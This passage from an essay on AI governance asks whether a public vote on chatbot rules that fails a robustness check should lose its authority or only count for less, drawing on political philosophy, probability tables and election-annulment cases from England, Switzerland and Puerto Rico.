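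Abiri would prefer the public to help draft the constitutions that companies use for training. That would give participants more control over the options than Frazier's council, which could only choose among finished texts. The two ideas could be combined. Anyone may reuse Anthropic's constitution without permission, so a group of citizens could keep the parts they like, rewrite the rest, gather 100,000 signatures and submit their version to such a council. If the council selected their version, Anthropic could still decline to use it, but would then have to train its models on another text the council had chosen or give up the federal contracts that required an approved constitution.

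## Should a result that fails a robustness check lose its authority or only count for less?

Suppose a company promises to adopt whichever rule for its chatbot's answers to political questions wins a Borda count. Giving the chatbot's opinion wins, but an outsider then removes the option of refusing to answer and recounts the ballots, and giving a neutral summary wins instead. The company could decide that the vote no longer binds it and let its staff choose, which would strip the result of its authority. Or it could discount the result, treating the vote as a reason to have the chatbot give its opinion, but a weaker one than before.

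Discounting a result that fails a robustness check makes sense only if a duty to follow a vote can be stronger or weaker, and many philosophers assume it can't.

### Does authority come in degrees?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers, in outline, that an authority serves people by helping them act on reasons they already have. Its decisions bind them if they follow those reasons better by obeying than by deciding for themselves.

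An authority's decision helps people only if they stop working things out for themselves. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's claim that an authority's decision "is not just another reason to be added to the others" but is meant to replace the reasons on which it depends. Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about a deposit, and an arbitrator awards it to the tenant. If the landlord then weighs the ruling against the arguments the arbitrator has already heard, there was no point in going to the arbitrator.

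On Raz's view, a company that owes obedience to a vote has to stop asking whether O is a wise rule. If it weighs the vote against its staff's opinion of O, it is treating the vote as advice. So a result that "counts for less" doesn't seem to have any authority in Raz's sense.

The company can still run a robustness check, because the check examines how the participants reached O, not whether O is a good rule. Similarly, the landlord can reject the ruling if the arbitrator was drunk, and he can find that out without reopening the question of who damaged the carpet. Raz's account therefore allows the check, but it suggests that a failure should end the duty altogether.

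(The title of Himma's article states an objection to this sort of account, that knowing better than someone doesn't give you a right to command them. If that is correct, a company wouldn't owe obedience to the participants just because they were better judges of chatbot manners than its staff.)

Brinkmann (2024), in *Degrees of Legitimacy*, finds that most philosophers treat the right to rule as something an institution either has or lacks, while a growing minority think it comes in degrees. He warns against confusing the right with the grounds for having it. A driving examiner counts faults, but the candidate still either passes or fails. Similarly, the duty to follow the result of a public input exercise could be all or nothing, even if the exercise can be more or less fair and its result more or less stable.

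Brinkmann looks for a clear sense in which the right itself could be greater or smaller. One proposal ranks types of right. At the lowest level, an institution is only permitted to impose its decisions. At the next, other people also have a duty not to interfere, and at the highest, the institution can create duties to obey. A failed check could then lower the vote for O by a level or two, so that the company may adopt O but doesn't have to. Brinkmann objects that three levels are too few to compare one liberal democracy with another. That is a problem for ranking states, but a company mostly needs to know whether it must adopt a rule or only may.

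Another proposal, from the political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, measures an institution's legitimacy partly by how many kinds of reasons its decisions exclude. This fits well with Raz. A result that passed every check might exclude both the staff's opinion of the rule and the sales department's worries about it. A less robust result might exclude only the staff's opinion, so a serious commercial cost could still override it. The vote would still fully bind the company against the reasons it excluded, rather than serving only as advice.

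Brinkmann has a good objection to measuring legitimacy by its effect on people's reasons. If a morally dubious government orders a necessary quarantine in a pandemic, its citizens have strong reasons to comply, but only because they shouldn't infect each other. The government hasn't gained any right to rule them. Similarly, if participants vote for a warning before advice on fasting, the company may have a strong duty to include it because some users could hurt themselves. The company would have that duty without a vote, so the strength of the duty doesn't measure the vote's authority.

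He finds none of the proposals satisfactory as they stand, though he doesn't think the problems are insurmountable. Until someone solves them, a company that claims its public vote has "partial authority" should have to say which of its own reasons the vote still excludes.

### Binding results and advisory results

Much of this difficulty disappears if the result was only advice, since people weigh advice against other reasons and often discount it. The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI were advisory, so either company could have given less weight to a finding that failed a robustness check without breaking any commitment.

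A binding result is harder to discount because the company has to either adopt the rule or reject it. Applying the rule in only some conversations would please almost nobody. Whether the company strips the result of its authority or discounts it, the decision goes back to the staff, but they have to take the vote into account only if the result is discounted.

A company shouldn't be able to call a vote binding beforehand and then advisory once it has seen the result, because the vote would then bind it only when it already agreed with the outcome.

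### How much evidence a shaky vote gives

Discounting a result makes most sense on the epistemic view, which values a vote as evidence. Suppose the company wants to know whether a majority would back rule X on an open list, one that anyone can add options to. Before the exercise, it thinks the chances are even. How much it learns from a win for X depends on how often X would win if a majority would back it on an open list, and how often X would win if a majority would not.

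| X wins if a majority would back it | X wins if a majority would not | Probability of majority backing after X wins | Probability after X loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 20% of the time | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the company ran 200 exercises, half of them about rules that a majority would back, then at the first row's rates X would win 90 times in that half and 20 times in the other. So 90 of its 110 wins, or 82%, would reflect majority support. In the second row, X also wins 110 times, but only 60 of those wins, or 55%, reflect majority support. In the last row, X wins equally often with or without majority support, so the company learns nothing from a win.

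A failed robustness check moves an exercise down the table because it suggests that the option list strongly affects which option wins. In the bottom row, discounting the vote means ignoring it, so a result that loses all its value as evidence is the extreme case of a result that counts for less.

A win can even be evidence that a rule lacks majority support. Suppose that when the company expects people to like rule X, it offers X alongside serious rivals, and X wins 90% of the time. When it expects people to dislike X, the only alternative it offers is a chatbot that insults the user, and X always wins. An outsider who sees only the winner, and knows that the company's expectations are usually right, should become slightly less confident that a majority backs X.

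Weak evidence can also add up. A win in the second row multiplies the odds in favor of X by 1.2, while a win in the first row multiplies them by 4.5. Nine second-row wins, on lists that different people wrote independently, would therefore give the company slightly stronger evidence than one first-row win. This is a good reason not to throw shaky results away. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar proposal, which is to grade people's answers by how informative they are.

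However, nobody observes these rates directly. Organizers can rerun an exercise with other lists and see how often the winner changes, but to estimate the rates they also need to know what people would choose from an open list, which is what they were trying to find out. The figures are better for comparing exercises than for scoring a single one.

### Why the arithmetic does not create a duty

The probability that a majority backs X depends on what the company believed beforehand. Suppose its staff thought the chance was 10%. After X wins in the strongest exercise in the table, they should raise it to one in three. They can accept the evidence and still conclude that the public probably doesn't want X. But if the company can set aside the public's decision because it had doubts beforehand, the public has no authority over it.

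A good opinion poll could supply the same evidence as a vote, but nobody has a duty to obey a poll. Someone who wins an election by a handful of votes still takes the seat, even though so narrow a win is poor evidence of what the voters want. The duty to follow a result must therefore come from something other than the probability that it reflects what voters want, such as a promise, a law or a fair procedure.

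Epistemic proceduralists could reply that authority depends on how well the procedure does in general, not on the probability that a single vote is right. This avoids the problem of the company's prior beliefs, but it leaves open which votes count as the same procedure. An exercise may do well on lists where one option beats all the others, but no better than a lottery on lists where the preferences form a cycle. If the company already knows that the preferences in its vote form a cycle, the procedure's good average record gives it little reason to obey the result.

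A cycle also undermines the table's arithmetic, which depends on X either having a majority behind it or not. In the vote on political questions, a majority prefers N to O but not to R, so the company has to ask about each pair separately.

### The case for stripping a fragile result

A company that has a result will want to announce it. "The public chose a chatbot that gives its opinion" is a simple message, and the company can use it to silence critics who would otherwise ask why it made that choice. That 65 of 100 participants preferred a neutral summary to an opinion would appear in an appendix, if at all. A company that only discounts the result privately can still claim this false mandate, but one that has to set the result aside has nothing to announce. One can find this claim about the popular will misleading without accepting Riker's whole argument against the popular will.

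Taking all authority away from results that fail a robustness check also changes the incentives of whoever writes the option list. A company that wants a mandate then has to write a list whose result will pass the check, whereas if failed results only counted for less, it could slant the list and still get some authority from the result.

If a result loses its authority when it fails a robustness check, companies have a reason to write a sound option list only if they want a public mandate. A company that would rather decide for itself can deliberately write a list whose result will fail the check, and then make the decision without the public.

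Training is a further reason for caution because mistakes can be hard to undo. Editing a written rule takes a minute, but the model has to learn the change through more training, and training on one rule can affect other behavior, as it did in Anthropic's early research models. A company also can't recall copies of a model it has released for anyone to download. It seems reasonable to require a firmer result before taking a step that is hard to undo than before changing a setting.

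But that argument supports waiting more than it supports letting the staff choose. If the staff train the model on N because the vote for O was fragile, their choice will be just as hard to reverse.

### The case for discounting it

When a company sets a public vote aside, someone still has to decide. Perhaps a product manager brings three drafts to a meeting, and the staff there pick the second. Nobody tests whether they would have chosen differently with a fourth draft or different wording. They might well have, since they are also subject to framing effects and can have cyclical preferences. It would be odd to reject the public's answer for a fault that the staff's decision probably shares and that nobody looks for.

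Staff who rely on their own judgment don't claim to speak for the public, so their judgment has no democratic authority to lose. Defenders of stripping the result of its authority could answer with this point, and it explains why the company shouldn't describe O as the public's choice, but it gives the staff no reason to ignore what 100 people told them.

A strict test also lets the company discard results it dislikes. With enough alternative lists, almost any result will fail on one of them. Suppose a result is sound, but each alternative list has a 5% chance of reversing it by accident, because of the particular people in the sample or a badly worded option. If the company tries 20 independent lists, there is a 64% chance that at least one reverses the result. The company could run these checks only when it dislikes a result, and every check it published would still be accurate.

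The majority preference between each pair of rules stays the same even when a different option list changes the winner. If the company discards the whole exercise because O's victory was fragile, it also loses those three robust findings.

### Three votes with something wrong

When a vote is flawed, English courts ask whether the flaw affected the result. The leading case, the Court of Appeal's *Morgan v Simpson* (1974), concerned a seat on the Greater London Council. Simpson, the Labour candidate, beat Morgan, the Conservative, by 10,340 votes to 10,329. But officials had rejected 44 ballots because polling staff had forgotten to stamp them. Of those, 31 were for Morgan and 13 were for Simpson, so Morgan would have won by seven votes if they had been counted.

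The law applied in *Morgan v Simpson* protects an election from challenge if officials substantially followed the law and their mistake did not affect the result. Lord Denning thought this meant a court must declare an election invalid if officials did not substantially follow the law, or if their mistake affected the result. The court declared the election void, according to a digest of the case.

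The test is stricter than it sounds. In the High Court case *Baxter v Fear & Ors* (2015), some Bournemouth voters had received the wrong option list because the printers had put one ward's ballot papers inside the covers meant for another. As a result, 115 people lost their vote in an election for three council seats. Baxter came fourth, 64 votes behind Decent, 105 behind Marley and 141 behind Fear.

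The court accepted that the mistake had very probably made no difference to who won. Baxter needed to gain 65 votes on Decent among those 115 people. Another 56 people who had received the wrong papers came back to vote again, and Baxter and Decent got 15 votes each from them. But the judges refused to guess how the 115 would have voted, and thought Parliament could not have wanted courts to "peer into the voting booth". They held that the mistake had affected the election of Decent and Marley. Fear kept his seat because he would have finished ahead of Baxter even if all 115 had voted for her and none for him.

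An English court voids an election result if simple subtraction shows that someone else could have won, however unlikely that is. It doesn't let the result stand with less weight. The court judges each seat separately, so one badly run vote can void two winners' results and leave a third's standing.

A result can also be open to challenge even when removing the invalid votes doesn't change who won. In the High Court's *Babington and Ors v Cooper and Ors* (2022), about 20 people had voted in a parish by-election without being entitled to. The judge ordered a recount without their ballots, and the same three candidates won. He still had to consider whether officials had run the election substantially according to the law. Organizers of a public-input exercise should likewise not treat passing a robustness check as proof that the process was fair.

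The comparison with option lists has an important limit, because English courts start from a correct ballot paper and assess the effect of a departure from it, whereas a menu-sensitive result comes from one of several defensible lists. In *Morgan v Simpson*, a Liberal candidate took 2,940 votes in a contest that Simpson won by 11. If the Liberal hadn't stood and those voters had leaned even slightly toward Morgan, she would have won. But the case was about 44 unstamped ballot papers, and the Liberal's presence on the ballot was not a flaw for the court to correct. English elections are therefore menu-sensitive, in that a different list of candidates can change the winner, but they keep their authority.

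Organizers also have less reason than judges to avoid guessing. Analyzing rankings that people gave them for that purpose doesn't break ballot secrecy, and organizers can ask people again.

A company that runs the robustness check on its own public input exercise is in much the same position as the House of Commons when it judged disputes about its own members' elections. *Legal Challenge to Elections* (2025), a Law Commission research paper, describes how partisanship affected those decisions and how the Commons' committees overlooked corruption that outside inquiries then found. Parliament gave the job to judges in 1868.

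The Swiss approach puts more weight on judgment. On February 28, 2016, Swiss voters narrowly rejected an initiative against higher taxes on married couples, by 1,664,224 votes to 1,609,152, according to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *withdrawal of initiative valid after annulled popular vote* (2020). Most cantons had accepted it, so it would have passed if about 27,500 people had switched from No to Yes. The government's booklet had told voters that about 80,000 two-earner couples paid more than they would if unmarried. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, reports that the government had forgotten to count couples with children and that the real figure was about 454,000.

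In April 2019 the court annulled the result, its first annulment of a nationwide vote. According to Swissinfo's *Historic verdict could force Swiss re-vote on family tax breaks*, the judges thought a different outcome was possible given the close result and the severity of the errors. Both factors are matters of degree, but the judges used them to reach a yes-or-no decision. The *Demokratie Newsletter* (2019), a University of Zurich summary of the judgment, adds that the irregularities were so serious that the need for legal certainty did not prevent the annulment. In June the Swiss Federal Council (2019) withdrew its official confirmation of the result but left in force the other votes held on the same day.

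The Swiss annulment is a better model for faults in briefing materials than for faults in option lists, because the government gave a false number that could be compared with the true one. When two option lists are both defensible, neither contains a mistake of this kind. Annulment was also relatively easy because voters had rejected the initiative, so there was no change in the law to undo. A company would find it much harder to annul a vote after training a model on the result. The annulment also didn't guarantee a second vote. The initiative's backers withdrew it, and the court ruled in October 2020 that they could.

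Puerto Rico's plebiscite of November 2012 comes closest to a vote whose result depended on the option list, because people disagreed about what the ballot should have offered. In the official count, about 54% voted against keeping the island's present status as a US territory. A second question asked everyone, whatever their first answer, to choose among statehood, independence and a form of free association with the United States. About 834,000 people chose statehood, or 61% of those who chose an option. If the total includes the nearly 500,000 people who left the question blank, statehood's share falls to about 45%.

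Many voters left the second question blank in protest. The Popular Democratic Party, which supported the existing commonwealth status, had urged its voters not to answer because the list had no commonwealth option it could accept. On the first question, about 828,000 people had voted to keep the present status, nearly as many as chose statehood on the second. Some may have done both, so the totals don't show which option would have won on a single ballot with all four.

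The plebiscite was advisory, since only Congress can admit a state. Congress didn't treat the 61% as a mandate, and in 2014 it set aside money toward another vote. It seems to have discounted the result and then supported a rerun. The majority against the present status didn't depend on the disputed second list.

But an opposition party had organized the protest in Puerto Rico, so outsiders could tell what the blank ballots meant, whereas a participant who skips a question about chatbots may just be bored. Puerto Rico's elected legislature had also written the ballot and could call another plebiscite without waiting for Congress. Participants in a company's exercise can't write the options or order another vote.

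### Positions in between

A company could promise to obey only the parts of a result that hold on every reasonable list, much as the English court let Fear keep his seat. In the original fasting example, warning first (B) beats both refusal and a free answer, so the company would have to adopt it. On political questions, the insulting rule loses on any list that offers an alternative, so the company would have to avoid that rule but could choose freely among N, O and R.

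This seems right, and it avoids partial duties because the company must fully follow whatever part of the result survives the check. But the company gets the most freedom when the public is most divided, which gives it a reason to hope for division. The promise could include a lottery for those cases, so that the company doesn't make the choice itself.

Requiring results to pass a robustness check could also leave only platitudes, as the vague statements on the Habermolt website suggest. If "be fair and balanced" is the only rule that wins on every list, a company could train its chatbot to do almost anything and still claim to obey the public.

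The outcome of a robustness check also depends on which option lists count as reasonable. Once somebody suggests that the chatbot ask why the user wants to know, B loses on every list that includes the new option. Whoever decides which lists to test therefore has some of the same agenda control as whoever wrote the original list.

We could also demand stronger evidence for loosening a safeguard than for adding one. Suppose the chatbot now refuses questions about fasting, and participants vote to let it answer with a warning. Suppose also that wrongly loosening the rule does four times as much harm as wrongly keeping it. Then loosening is worthwhile only if it is at least four times as likely to be right as wrong, a probability of at least 0.8. If we treat the public's backing as a sign that the change is right, a win in the strongest exercise in the earlier table just meets that threshold,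 at 0.82, while a win in the weaker one falls well short, at 0.55.

If the harms are the same but the chatbot currently answers with a warning and the vote is about making it refuse, refusal is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2. Even odds are already above that threshold, so the company would add the safeguard without asking anybody. A public rejection in a reliable exercise would lower the probability to 0.11 and stop the change. A rejection in the weaker exercise would lower it only to 0.44, and the company would still go ahead. The public therefore has a real say only when the exercise is reliable.

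That may be acceptable for dangerous requests. But the rule would also make safeguards accumulate, since each is easier to add than to remove, and McGann's objection to supermajorities applies to the people who have to live with those safeguards. Some users will fast even if the chatbot refuses to help, and the refusal leaves them without advice that could keep them safer. People will also disagree about what counts as a safeguard. Refusing to discuss politics protects users from a slanted chatbot but also keeps information from them, and a company that can decide how to classify such a change can choose how strict the test will be.

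A company could borrow from English election law to limit the search for reasons to discard a result. An election stands unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period, as the High Court notes in the Bournemouth case. The Law Commission has proposed restating the grounds for challenge so that a breach counts only if it was fundamental or materially affected the result, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Electoral Petitions*. The company could treat a public vote as binding unless a challenger shows an independent reviewer, within perhaps two months, an equally defensible list on which another rule wins. If the challenge succeeded, the participants would vote again on a list that combined the two.

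Under this arrangement the company couldn't keep looking for faults for years, and it would have to accept a fragile result if nobody challenged it. The arrangement would work well when the original list had left out something people wanted, as with the question about why the user wants to fast. It would work badly for a cycle, because one challenger could ask for a list of only N and O, another could ask for only N and R, and combining their lists would produce the one the company started with.
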